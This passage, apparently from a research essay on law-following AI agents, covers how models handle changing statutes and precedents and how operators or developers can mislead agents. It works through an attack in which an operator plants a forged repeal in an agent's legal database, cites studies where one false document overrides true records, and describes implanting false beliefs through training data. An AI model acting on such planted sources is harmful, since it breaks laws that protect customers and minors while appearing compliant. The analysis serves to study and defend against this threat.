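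The models had the relevant knowledge but mostly failed to use it when a case called for it. When shown the text of a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or an earlier statute, they answered 88 to 100 percent of 50 questions correctly. They also got more than 80 percent right on a short test of the rules about which version applies when.

The reminder in the last column was to pay attention to when events happened and whether the law was retroactive. It gave no rule for choosing between versions, yet it raised all nine scores. A longer reminder summarising non-retroactivity and its exceptions helped some models further. With reasoning turned off, most models gained little from either reminder. Qwen3-30B without reasoning scored 29 percent on old-law cases, better than any model in the table, but got worse with both reminders.

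Huang and colleagues tested the reminders only on old-law cases. An instruction that merely pushed models towards older law would also have raised those scores, while causing new mistakes in cases under the Code. The researchers found that four models became less certain of their next word when reasoning about versions, which fits the idea that the reminder made them reconsider. Still, someone should test such a reminder on both old-law and Code cases before an operator adds it to an agent's instructions.

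Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored up to 41 percent on old-law cases and Claude Opus 5.5 up to 32 percent, while both stayed around 70 percent on cases under the Code. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on old-law cases at its highest reasoning setting than at the lowest setting that used reasoning.

*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026), a Korean test with similar results, described a change in the law and asked when an offence and its trial must have taken place for a given outcome to be possible. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 answered 60 percent correctly when the new rule applied but only 5 percent when the old one did, where guessing would score 25 percent. At its highest reasoning setting, it scored 77 percent under the new rule and 49 percent under the old one. Reasoning helped much more here than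 in the Chinese cases, perhaps because the questions stated that the law had changed.

### Too new for one case and too old for another

A model can prefer new law and still fall behind the law, because the newest version it remembers may not be the newest version that exists. Suppose a legislature amended a statute in 2021 and again in 2026, and an agent's model has a training cutoff in 2025. The agent may apply the 2021 version both to conduct from 2018, for which it is too new, and to conduct from late 2026, for which it is too old.

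When Fan and colleagues asked models to recite Chinese statutes as they stood in different years, the models did best on versions from around 2021 and 2022, near their training cutoffs, and worse on earlier and later ones.

However, a model does not always apply the latest version of a law in its training data. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on Indian contract law, including a 2018 amendment that was well within their training period. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, answered every question on how contracts are formed correctly but only seven of ten on the amendment and related developments. Perplexity got six and Meta AI five, and the errors tended to repeat courts' pre-2018 reasoning. Ten questions are too few to give a reliable error rate. Still, a plausible explanation for the difference is that China's Code replaced whole statutes amid enormous publicity,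 while the Indian amendment competed with decades of earlier judgments.

Filtering a database by date fixes both mistakes if the software has the right date. But a case file may contain the dates of a contract, a delivery, a missed payment and a lawsuit. Before the agent can set the filter, it has to work out which of these events determines which version of the law applies, and then whether an exception applies.

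### Changes that courts make

Unlike most new statutes, a new court ruling often governs earlier acts, because courts generally treat their interpretation of a statute as what it meant all along. In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that once it applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, other courts must apply that rule in every case still open, even to earlier events. So when the Court decided in 2024 that bump stocks were not machine guns, the decision also helped people accused of possessing one in 2020. But a court may not convict someone by stretching a criminal statute in a way that nobody could have foreseen.

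A ruling can also be temporary, and an agent may have to track several rulings on the same law. For example, a Texas judge had blocked the US requirement that companies report their owners, and the order applied nationwide. On 23 January 2025, the Supreme Court suspended that order while the appeal continued. An agent filing these reports for an accounting firm's clients might have concluded from this news that the clients had to report again. But a second Texas judge had suspended the underlying regulation on 7 January, and that order stayed in force until February, so the companies did not yet have to file.

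It can be risky to do something banned as soon as a court blocks the ban. In October 2021 a federal judge blocked a Texas law against most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy, and an appeals court restored it two days later. The law expressly barred clinics from arguing in their defence that they had relied on a court decision that another court later overturned. An agent usually loses little by filing an optional report while a law is suspended, but doing something the suspended law forbids may expose its principal to a penalty if the suspension ends.

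Some rulings protect only the people who brought the case. In March 2024 a federal judge in Alabama held the ownership-reporting law unconstitutional but exempted only the plaintiffs, who included a small-business association and its members. For a time, the accounting firm's agent would have needed to know whether each client had belonged to that association on the day of the ruling. Such questions have become more common since June 2025, when the Supreme Court restricted orders that block a federal policy for everyone.

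Courts can also disagree about what a law means. In January 2023 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that the ban on machine guns did not cover bump stocks, while the appeals court in Washington, D.C. had held that it did. The same federal statute had different effects in different places until the Supreme Court settled the question seventeen months later. Until then, an agent advising a gun shop would have needed to know the shop's location as well as the text of the statute.

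A higher court may reverse a new judgment from a lower court. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that this happens to about 7.8 percent of lower-court decisions. The risk is presumably greater than this average for a decision that strikes down a well-known statute, because the government has a strong reason to appeal.

### Recognising an overruled precedent

A court overrules an earlier decision when it declares that the decision is no longer binding precedent. In 2024, researchers at Stanford reported that a commercial legal research tool was still applying the "undue burden" test from *Casey* to abortion restrictions, two years after *Dobbs* had replaced it with a test much more favourable to legislatures. The tool could search a legal database, so a training cutoff alone does not explain the error. Courts had applied *Casey* for thirty years, and the text of their judgments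 stayed the same after the Supreme Court overruled it.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, studied a simpler version of the problem. They used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the majority in the later case had explicitly overruled the earlier one. They gave five models the full text of each later case, typically more than 17,000 words, and asked which case or cases it had overruled.

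Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 73 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-5 71 percent, although the answer was always in the text. Sometimes a model named only one of several overruled cases. For example, *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two decisions on evidence about murder victims, and one answer left out one of them. Models also named cases that the opinion only discussed or did not mention. GPT-5 scored 82 percent on opinions since 1954 but only 35 percent on the 17 pairs from before 1882.

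Zhang and colleagues then named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier. GPT-5 was right 75 percent of the time and wrongly denied the overruling 55 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 42 percent of the time, mostly because it answered "unknown" 131 times. When asked instead whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models correctly said no every time. A model could do this just by comparing the years, so the perfect score is little evidence of legal understanding.

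Most precedents lose authority less dramatically, for example when a later court criticises a decision, refuses to extend it or confines it to its facts. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models passages from 239 judgments that each discussed an earlier case, and asked them to classify how the judgment treated that case. The best result was 79 percent with five broad categories and 68 percent with finer ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model on the broad categories, recognised 21 of the 30 treatments that invalidated the earlier case. When it labelled a passage as noting a conflict between courts, it was right only about a third of the time.

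Lawyers usually check a precedent with a citator, a service whose editors record how later courts have treated each case. Demir and Canbaz cite studies showing that these services miss or mislabel a substantial share of negative treatments, such as overrulings. An agent should still use a citator, because it covers judgments that the agent would never think to read. But a precedent may no longer be good law even if the citator lists no negative treatment.

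It is unclear how often current commercial tools repeat the *Casey* error. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which such tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to 17 to 33 percent of queries, but that result dates from the same period as the error. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that later evaluations of legal AI are few and measure different tasks. The models in both studies of precedent have since had several successors, which probably read long opinions better, but that would not help an agent that retrieved *Casey* but not *Dobbs*.

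### What a legal record has to contain

An agent can cite a genuine, current rule and still be wrong because the rule does not cover the user's case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The rule allows 30 days in ordinary cases, but its next part allows 60 when a federal agency is a party. The paper proposes checking each legal claim for its jurisdiction, date, court, stage of proceedings and the standing of its source.

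An agent that acts on the law needs much of the same information in machine-readable form. The table lists the necessary fields, filled in for the ownership-reporting duty as it stood on 24 January 2025, the day after the Supreme Court's order.

| Field | Entry for the ownership-reporting duty |
|---|---|
| Source and territory | Federal statute and Treasury regulation, whole United States |
| Date passed | 1 January 2021 |
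| Date the duty began | 1 January 2024 |
| Acts or people covered, and the event that decides | Most small companies, with a deadline that depends on when the company was formed |
| End date, and anything saved after it | None |
| Court orders, and whether each is in force | First Texas order suspended, second Texas order in force, Alabama ruling in force and under appeal |
| Whom each order protects | Both Texas orders were nationwide, the Alabama ruling covers only the plaintiffs |
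| Conflicting decisions | Judges in Oregon and Virginia had refused to block the law |
| Date of last check | 24 January 2025 |

For a precedent, the record also needs the point on which a later court overruled or limited it. For an amended statute, it needs every earlier version and the dates of the conduct each version governs.

De Martim recommends storing the date a legal change took effect separately from the date the database recorded it. If the second Texas order had reached the database a day late, an operator could then tell whether the agent had misread the record or acted correctly on an incomplete one.

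The agent should treat an empty field as unknown. If the record does not show whether a ruling is under appeal, the agent should not assume that there is no appeal. Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest that a system missing a fact answer the part it can support, ask for the fact, or decline. The property company's agent could ask when a tenant sent an objection before telling her that it was void.

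## How control of the agent's sources becomes power to switch rules off

The operator, or a supplier the operator has chosen, will often maintain the legal record an agent consults. Suppose the online tobacco shop keeps a database of tobacco law for its agent, which is trained to obey the law. When the owner orders the agent to sell cigarettes to sixteen-year-olds, it refuses. The owner then adds a forged act of Congress to the database, dated last month, that abolishes the minimum age. The agent looks up the law before the next order, finds the act and makes the sale, even though its commitment to obeying the law is as strong as before.

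### Three ways to switch off a rule

A person has revocation power over a legal rule if they can make an agent stop treating that rule as binding, even if the rule is still law. The shop's owner cannot repeal an act of Congress and is still liable for the sale, but the agent will not apply the age limit while it believes the forgery.

People can switch off a rule for the agent in three ways. A principal can order the agent to ignore the rule. Someone with legal authority can change the rule itself, as a legislature does when it repeals a statute. Or someone can leave the rule as it is and change what the agent believes it to be, which usually requires source control, the ability to decide what the agent sees when it looks up the law.

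A trained-in commitment to obey the law protects a rule only against an order to ignore it. The commitment should not block lawful changes to the rule, which a government principal sometimes has the authority to make but a private business rarely does. It also cannot block changes to what the agent believes the law is, because an agent can follow the law only as it understands it. The table shows what happens to the age limit under each design.

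| Design | Owner orders the agent to ignore the limit | Congress really repeals it | Owner forges a repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied rules only | Limit off | Limit on until the owner edits the rules | No forgery needed |
| Trained to obey particular rules | Limit on | Limit wrongly on | Limit on |
| Trained to obey the law in general, and looks it up | Limit on | Limit off | Limit wrongly off |

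An agent trained to obey particular rules keeps obeying them whether a repeal is real or forged, because its commitment doesn't depend on what it believes the law says. An agent with a *de dicto* commitment, one to whatever the law says, can stay current because the rules it follows depend on its beliefs about the law. This also means that a forged repeal can mislead it.

### The argument and its first premise

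The argument that operators hold revocation power has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The agent obeys what it believes the law to be.
2. Its beliefs about current law come from the documents it retrieves.
3. The operator controls what it retrieves.
4. The operator can therefore make it stop treating a rule as binding.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the agent believes what it retrieves. If the agent read the forged act but didn't believe it, it would still refuse the sale.

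O'Keefe and colleagues build the first premise into their account of law-following AI, in which the AI avoids actions it believes would break the laws it must follow. But a developer may also have trained an agent to protect children or avoid serious harm, and the agent would still have those reasons to refuse if someone forged a repeal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* accordingly treats compliance with law as a minimum that complements other safeguards.

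A forged repeal of the law against murder would therefore achieve little. The argument is much stronger for rules that an agent has no moral reason to follow once they are no longer law, such as filing deadlines, licensing conditions and the form a tenant's objection must take. Businesses deal with many such rules.

### What memory can contradict

The second premise leaves out what the agent remembers from training. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) measured how well models hold to what they remember when given a false document. They collected 3,629 questions about dated news events and gave models a passage supporting either the true answer or a false one. The basic instructions allowed models to use their own knowledge and warned that the passage might be wrong.

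GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 42.7 percent of the time for events before its training cutoff and 92.0 percent of the time for later events. For o4-mini, the rates were 33.9 and 80.5 percent. The other three models tested on both periods adopted about 80 percent of the false answers even for older events. These models are no longer current, and the questions were not about law, but the difference between the two periods is relevant to keeping an agent's knowledge of the law current.

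A false report of a recent repeal concerns the period after the agent's training cutoff, so the agent can't disprove it from memory, even if it knows the old rule perfectly. The minimum age for buying tobacco may have been 21 at the cutoff and still have been repealed the following year. The agent can judge from memory only how surprising a repeal would be. It might reasonably doubt a report that the tobacco age had been abolished, because that would be front-page news, but a small change to a signature rule would surprise nobody.

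Telling a model to be careful can make it less accurate. Lai and Huang told GPT-5.1 to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then either answer from it or decline. Its rate of false answers about older events rose from 42.7 to 74.8 percent, mostly because it abandoned answers it had previously got right. Although the instruction included a check, it also made the passage the main authority.

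Another instruction warned that the passage might be misleading and told models to prefer their own knowledge. This recovered 82.5 to 98.9 percent of the correct answers lost under the checking instruction, depending on the model. It helped much less with recent events, which models knew little about. On a set of 902 recent questions, o4-mini's false answers fell only from 82.3 to 75.2 percent. An operator who planned to mislead the agent could also leave the warning out of its standing instructions.

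Training a model to use search can make it depend more on what it finds. *Search From the Start* (2026) describes a model that did worse from memory than comparison models but followed the evidence it was given more closely, whether that evidence was true or deliberately altered. Such a model would be easier to keep current with the law but also easier to deceive about it.

### What other sources can contradict

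An operator's control over what the agent retrieves ranges from slight to complete. The agent may use a web search run by its developer, a database run by the operator, or a connection that another company provides. Vinkius' *GovInfo (GPO Legislative Docs) MCP Server* is a commercial service that connects agents to official US government documents through what the company calls a "governed proxy". The shop's owner could not easily alter what such a service returns, but could disconnect it and leave the agent with only the shop's database.

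If the agent can also search the web, it will find many pages that still give the minimum age as 21. Experiments suggest that a single forged act can have considerable influence despite so much contrary evidence.

*DRNOISE* (2026) gave research agents 100 questions whose answers they had to piece together from business records. One question was which supplier had held a valid safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records led to the right answer, though no single record stated it. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking document that directly stated a wrong answer, and left the true records in place.

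| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

GPT-5.4 had found at least one true record every time, along with the false document. But it stopped earlier, after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and retrieved a complete set of records for only 16 questions instead of 45. When the researchers gave it all the original records along with the false document, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly. So it could usually resolve the conflict when it had the evidence, but it often did not gather enough.

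Legal research has a similar imbalance. A forged repeal directly states that a rule has ended, but nobody publishes regular notices that Congress has left a rule, such as the minimum age for buying tobacco, unchanged. The agent has to infer this from the absence of a repeal in a complete record. In *DRNOISE*, with the false document present, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63 when one set of records was replaced with a report that directly stated the truth. An official register listing the provisions currently in force might help a legal agent in the same way.

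Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* that adding one misleading document raised the share of research reports endorsing a chosen false conclusion from zero to 54.7 percent on average. Adding more misleading documents had no consistent further effect, and the document's rank in the search results had no consistent effect either.

Apparent authority mattered more, at least up to a point. Zhu and colleagues found that how often agents adopted the false conclusion varied substantially with the authority of the institution the document seemed to come from. In *DRNOISE*, a hedged forum post misled GPT-5.4 less often than a trade review, but an official-looking audit report misled it no more often than the review did. Even a crude forgery of a statute looks official, so an agent cannot rely on appearance to reject it.

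Several sources help only if no single person controls them all. Ten documents in the shop's database that confirm the repeal are no better than one, because the owner could have written all ten.

### What the agent's own doubts can do

Models can often recognise a false document when asked to check it. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search tools had all judged misleading. Three of these models also powered the research agents in the main experiment, where they often adopted the conclusions of documents they had rejected as checkers. Instructions to corroborate evidence and a separate check of the finished report both reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

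A model may also fail to object to errors it can detect. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models did not always object to statements they could identify as false when asked to verify them. They objected less when a statement was attributed to a textbook than when it was attributed to a friend. This is worrying because a company's legal database is more like a textbook.

A principal may not need a document if the agent accepts a false claim within an instruction. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested four models with questions about recent news, some of which contained a false claim. On ordinary questions, all four scored between 88 and 96 percent. On questions containing false claims, GPT-5 scored 19 percent and Grok 4, the best of the four, scored about 70 percent. A model's accuracy on ordinary questions is therefore a poor guide to how well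 it resists false claims.

Models catch some false claims about law. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested models on Saudi data-protection law and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In 52 responses to questions that gave the wrong article number, models rejected the error 63.5 percent of the time and accepted it 19.2 percent of the time. But those errors concerned existing law, which the models could have learned in training.

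*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a forged repeal. The researchers wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how EU acts affect one another, for example by repealing or extending an earlier act. In one part of the study, they altered details in the documents supplied to the models, such as when or where an act applied. The models trusted false but authoritative-looking legal text too readily, even though their instructions allowed them to disregard anything misleading. Larger models were more prone to this, but most of the models tested were small, and none was a leading model of late 2026.

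Models handled medical questions better than legal ones. Molfetta and colleagues attribute this to the fact that medical claims have to fit a fairly stable body of facts, such as the number of chambers in the heart, whereas the law can differ between places and change from year to year. A legislature could set a tax deadline on almost any date, so an agent has less reason to find a forged rule implausible.

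Some newer models resist fabricated claims much better than older ones. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) studied how false claims spread between agents after one of them writes an article about something that does not exist. Claude Opus 5 later recommended the invented thing 15.3 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 did so 35.5 percent of the time, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash 65.0 percent. When the agents searched again, the rates fell only to 13.1, 30.1 and 60.6 percent.

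Even a 15 percent acceptance rate would not be very reassuring if the agent's operator were dishonest, because the operator can repeat a false claim and the agent may not remember rejecting it. If each of ten attempts had an independent 15 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 percent. Real attempts would not be independent, because an agent that rejected a claim once would probably have similar reasons to reject it again. But the average acceptance rate still understates a persistent operator's chance of success.

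More scepticism also makes an agent slower to accept true changes. When Lai and Huang told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to check passages about recent events, its false answers fell from 71.6 to 60.9 percent. But its correct answers from true passages also fell, from 71.6 to 56.0 percent, mostly because it declined to answer. An agent that doubted every reported amendment would be hard to deceive, but it would keep following the law as it stood at its training cutoff.

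The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong for every rule and every agent. An operator can probably switch off an unremarkable rule by reporting a recent change to it, especially if the operator controls everything the agent can read. The operator has less power if the rule is well known, the agent has independent sources or the model is more sceptical, but nobody has measured how much less for statutes.

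### Six cases

Operators can give an agent a wrong picture of the law without forging anything. The table compares six situations and what the agent could detect in each.

| Situation | Is anyone at fault? | What could the agent detect? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator supplies a forged repeal | Yes, the operator is dishonest | Perhaps nothing in the text, but an independent official record would lack the act |
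| The operator reports a true repeal from which it profits | No | The operator's interest, and an independent record would confirm the repeal |
| The database holds an old copy of the statute | Usually careless, but dishonest if the operator knows and wants the old rule | The copy's age, if it has a date, but not what has changed since |
| The database omits one act | Careless or dishonest | Often nothing, unless another document refers to the missing act |
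| The operator supplies a biased legal memo | Dishonest if the operator presents it as neutral advice | Misused or missing authorities, if the agent can read the originals |
| The agent has no outside access | Not necessarily | That it cannot check what the operator tells it |

The forged repeal and the true one can look identical in the operator's database. The agent can't tell them apart by the operator's financial interest either, because the tobacco shop would profit from both. Businesses have good reason to tell their agents promptly about legal changes that loosen restrictions on them, so many true reports will come from operators who stand to gain.

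Outdated copies of the law are probably a more common problem than forged ones. De Martim observes that earlier legal AI systems invented citations, while systems that use retrieval now tend to cite real documents that are outdated or incomplete. The agent receives the same text, and so acts the same way, whether the operator forgot to replace the old copy or kept it on purpose, although the difference matters for the operator's liability.

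A missing act is harder to notice than an outdated copy. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested models on fire-safety regulations and found that, when some of the relevant law was missing, they often gave unsupported answers instead of declining to answer. A missing ban is worse, because the remaining law may seem to answer the question completely. If the grocer's database lacks the act that bans selling energy drinks to children, the agent will find a general freedom to sell soft drinks and no exception to it.

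An operator could also omit laws selectively, by entering every repeal on the day it takes effect but every new ban six months late. Each document in the database would be genuine, but the agent would consistently see the law as more permissive than it is. An auditor who checked only the documents' authenticity would find nothing wrong.

A biased memo gives the agent more to examine, because it makes an argument and cites authorities. Taranukhin and Shwartz point out that a blog post, a dissenting opinion, an agency's FAQ and a controlling statute do not support the same kind of claim. If a memo presents a dissent as the court's ruling, an agent that reads the judgment can discover the error. It will have more trouble with a memo that cites only genuine rulings but omits the one that matters.

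The agent must also be disposed to look for the problem in its operator's memo. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, classifies ways in which models' advice can favour a client. For example, a model may treat the client's self-serving account as established fact, or ask follow-up questions that complete the client's theory instead of testing it. An agent with these habits would be bad at finding faults in the memo. A memo from the operator's lawyer can also give the agent a ready-made rationalisation. O'Keefe and colleagues want a way to tell whether an agent is merely rationalising or making a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable reading of the law.

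An operator may have good reasons to cut an agent off from outside sources, such as protecting patients' records or military secrets. But the operator then controls all of the agent's sources. An isolated agent can at least know that it cannot independently confirm a repeal, whereas an agent connected to an incomplete database may think it has checked.

### An open switch and a hidden one

If the agent's rules are supplied to it, the tobacco shop's owner can easily switch off the age limit by deleting a line, but the deletion can leave clear evidence. If the shop keeps earlier versions of its instructions, an inspector can see that the line was there on Monday and gone on Tuesday, and perhaps who deleted it. Even without earlier versions, the missing line may be obvious to anyone who reads the current instructions.

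If the agent's commitment to obeying the law is trained in but the operator controls its legal database, the agent's instructions might still require it to obey all applicable law. The log would show that the agent looked up the minimum age before the sale, found an act abolishing it and concluded that the sale was lawful. This would look like careful compliance to someone who did not know that the act was forged.

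Logging an agent's searches is not enough to detect tampering with its sources. Vinkius advertises that every request through its service is auditable, and an inspector could use such a log to see which documents an agent requested and received. But the inspector could not tell from the log whether those documents were genuine, or what the agent would have found in a complete collection. Detecting a forgery would require a copy of the text the agent read and an independent record to compare it with.

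Rules about law-following AI could miss this problem too. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that developers might have to disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow. The developer of the tobacco shop's agent could truthfully answer "all of them". They also outline a possible rule making anyone who deploys an agent strictly liable if it is not law-following. But an agent that sincerely relies on a forged repeal is still law-following by their account, because it avoids what it believes to be illegal. A legislature that adopted such a rule would need to add a separate duty concerning the agent's sources. The owner could still be liable under ordinary law for the illegal sale.

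This does not make supplied rules the safer choice. An owner can delete a supplied rule in seconds without forging anything, perhaps on the pretext of shortening the instructions. Forging an act of Congress is a deliberate deception that is hard to explain away, and many people who would quietly delete a rule would hesitate to do it. A trained-in commitment therefore helps deter owners who are unwilling to lie openly. It protects much less against neglect, since an operator can let a database go out of date without lying to anyone.

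### The developer's version of the same power

Training current law into the model reduces the operator's power, because the model then relies less on the operator's documents. But it gives more power to the developer, who chooses the training data. Slocum and colleagues used synthetic documents to implant false beliefs in models, and a developer could write similar documents describing a repeal that never happened.

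*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compares the answers and actions of eight models trained on false documents with those of models trained on matching true ones. At the reported dose, the models trained on false documents gave the false answer to a direct question at least 95.8 percent of the time. But in a game where the correct card to play depended on factual answers, false training increased choices of the wrong card by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

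The developer may therefore have less power over what an agent does than over what it says, though a card game is weak evidence of how an agent would treat a customer. The gap also makes auditing harder, because an inspector who asked an agent about the minimum age would learn how it answers, but not necessarily what it would do with an order from a sixteen-year-old.

A model can also retain a general impression from false training data after losing the details. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts that exaggerated the number of people arrested for arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models no longer repeated the inflated number but still claimed that people had been arrested for arson. A model might similarly lose the details of a false statute but retain the false idea that some conduct is legal.

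Unlike an operator, the developer can also weaken the agent's commitment to law or change what the agent accepts as a source of law. If the developer runs the agent's web search too, it controls both memory and retrieval. However, one developer's model may serve thousands of operators, so a false rule trained into it would affect many people who have reason to notice and complain, whereas an operator's forgery may affect only one shop.

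### Facts about the law and facts about the customer

An operator might object that the agent already has to trust it about facts, so the agent has no reason to be more suspicious about the law. The tobacco shop's agent, for example, cannot see the customer and relies on the shop's age check. If the shop falsely reports that a sixteen-year-old is 34, the sale is just as illegal as one based on a forged repeal.

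The agent depends on the operator less for the law than for facts about a customer, partly because the law is public. It can consult many statutes and judgments without the operator's help, but it usually has no independent way to find out a customer's age, so it has little choice but to trust the operator about that.

The two kinds of claim also differ in scope. A lie about one customer's age leads to one illegal sale, while a forged repeal of the age limit affects every customer until somebody discovers it. The age limit exists partly to restrain the shop, and if the agent accepts the shop's word about whether the limit exists, the shop can release itself from it.

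Criminal law makes a similar distinction. Some US states protect a shop assistant who reasonably relied on a customer's convincing false identification, but a manager's statement that the age limit had been abolished is generally no defence. The Model Penal Code, a template that has influenced many American criminal statutes, excuses reasonable reliance on certain official statements of the law that later prove wrong. These include statutes, judgments and interpretations by the public body responsible for the law, but not an employer's assurance.

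Still, many factual claims have legal consequences as broad as a repeal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* asks who should be authorised to decide which jurisdiction's law an agent follows, and suggests the decision could draw on information about the user or the operator. If the tobacco shop tells its agent that all its customers live in a country where the minimum age is 18, the agent stops applying the American limit, even though the shop has said nothing false about American law. A claim that the business holds a licence or that a court order exempts it could have a similar effect.

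In deciding how much to trust a claim, the agent should consider how many actions the claim would permit and whether it can check the claim independently, as well as whether the claim is legal or factual. It can often look up a licence in a public register, and delivery addresses can contradict a claim about where customers live. But if the shop falsely reports that every customer has passed an age check, the agent may have no way to discover the lie, even if it has carefully verified the statute.

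## When the principal can lawfully change or interpret the law

The owner of the tobacco shop cannot lawfully abolish the age limit, so the shop's agent should never treat the owner's word as a change in the law. But legislatures pass statutes, ministers and agencies issue regulations, presidents sign executive orders, and courts decide what the law means. When one of these principals uses an agent, it may lawfully change a rule the agent has been obeying, and the agent should then follow the new rule. However, an agent that accepts every change its government announces cannot restrain that government, and proponents of law-following AI want restraint most in government work.

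### Orders and enactments

An institution with the power to make law can use it only in certain ways. In 1975 the US House of Representatives voted to cancel an official decision that let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. A statute allowed either chamber of Congress to do this alone. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that the vote had no effect, because Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. On that reasoning, an immigration agency's AI agent should disregard one chamber's vote but obey an act of Congress with the same content.

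An agent that makes this distinction can follow its principal's laws and still refuse its principal's illegal orders. The distinction works well for legislatures, whose acts leave a public record of votes and signatures. It helps less with a president or minister, who may give an order and make law with the same signature. Under the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, for example, ministers can make emergency regulations that override acts of Parliament, although these lapse seven days after reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Interpretation is even harder to deal with, because an official who interprets a law claims not to be changing it.

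### Who interprets the law for the executive branch

The research agenda in *Law-Following AI* includes the question of whether requiring the executive branch to use law-following agents would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that the president can issue interpretations that bind the whole executive branch. Presidents usually delegate this power to the attorney general, who delegates it to the Office of Legal Counsel, a small group of lawyers in the Justice Department.

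The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel answers legal questions from the White House and federal agencies, often before they act. By long custom, officials treat its written opinions as binding unless the president or the attorney general overrules them, but courts don't have to follow them. The opinions matter most on questions that courts seldom reach, such as when a president may use military force without asking Congress. They can also protect the people who rely on them. In 2004 the office withdrew a 2002 memo on interrogation that had defined torture very narrowly, but in 2009 the attorney general still promised not to prosecute interrogators who had acted in good faith and within the office's advice.

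In February 2025 President Trump set out this authority in Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025). Section 7 makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". Employees need permission to advance a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States. The order also covers agencies that Congress set up to be independent, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

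The order binds the official who deploys an agent, who might have to configure it to follow the president's reading. It does not directly bind software, because it takes its definition of "employees" from a statute about officers and individuals appointed to the civil service. The order contains no rule for an interpretation that a court has rejected, beyond a general clause requiring officials to carry out the order consistently with applicable law.

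A federal judge dismissed an early challenge to section 7 in June 2025 because the Democratic Party committees that brought the case had not shown that the president was about to use the section against the Federal Election Commission. *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists 16 cases from the year to June 2026 in which courts newly blocked a federal policy nationwide, and none concerns this order.

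Whether an agent's refusal would intrude on the president's authority depends partly on who else could do the work. If an agent declines to act on an interpretation it believes is illegal, the interpretation remains the executive branch's official position, and the president can give the task to a human official who accepts it. Human employees can already refuse some orders, since federal law protects them from retaliation for disobeying an order that would require them to break the law. But if agents had replaced most of the officials who could do the task, their refusal would amount to a veto, and the constitutional objection would be much stronger.

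### One judge and every agent

In the agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues also ask how to avoid concentrating power in the courts. They imagine that a single judge of a district court, the lowest general level of the federal courts, could change the interpretation of the law for every law-following agent at once. Even if all judges acted in good faith, one judge's mistake or unusual philosophy would then do more harm than it does now, when thousands of officials and lawyers each decide how to interpret a ruling. The pressure on judges would also grow as agents did more important work.

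A well-informed agent should not react to a ruling in this way, because a district court's decision is not binding precedent for other judges, even in the same district. But district judges had claimed the power to order the government to stop applying a policy to anyone. The U.S. Supreme Court restricted that power in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025). Three judges had blocked an executive order that denied citizenship to some children born in the United States to parents who were there unlawfully or temporarily. The Court held, six to three, that such "universal injunctions" probably exceed the authority Congress has given federal courts.

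A judge may still give the people who sued complete relief. The Court explained that for a pregnant plaintiff, this means the government must treat her own child as a citizen, and that protecting everyone else's children would not make her relief any more complete. The Court did not decide whether the executive order was lawful.

This leaves an awkward choice for an agent that processes passport applications. A court order might protect only the plaintiff's child, while the judge's reasoning implies the policy is illegal for every child. If the agent follows only the order, it will apply a probably illegal policy to everyone who has not sued. If it follows the reasoning, it will recreate the universal injunction the Court rejected, without a court order.

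*CASA* slowed nationwide orders but did not end them. The Congressional Research Service counted 34 cases with such orders in the five months before the decision and 16 in the year after it. Fourteen of the first 34 orders were still in force nationwide at the end of that year. The Court had allowed broad orders where a plaintiff needs one for complete relief. It also left open class actions that protect a nationwide class of people, and rulings that set aside an agency's policy altogether. Hepsen's *Immigration Ruling Maps Alternative To Universal Injunctions* describes a Rhode Island federal court that set aside policies freezing immigration cases for nationals of 39 countries.

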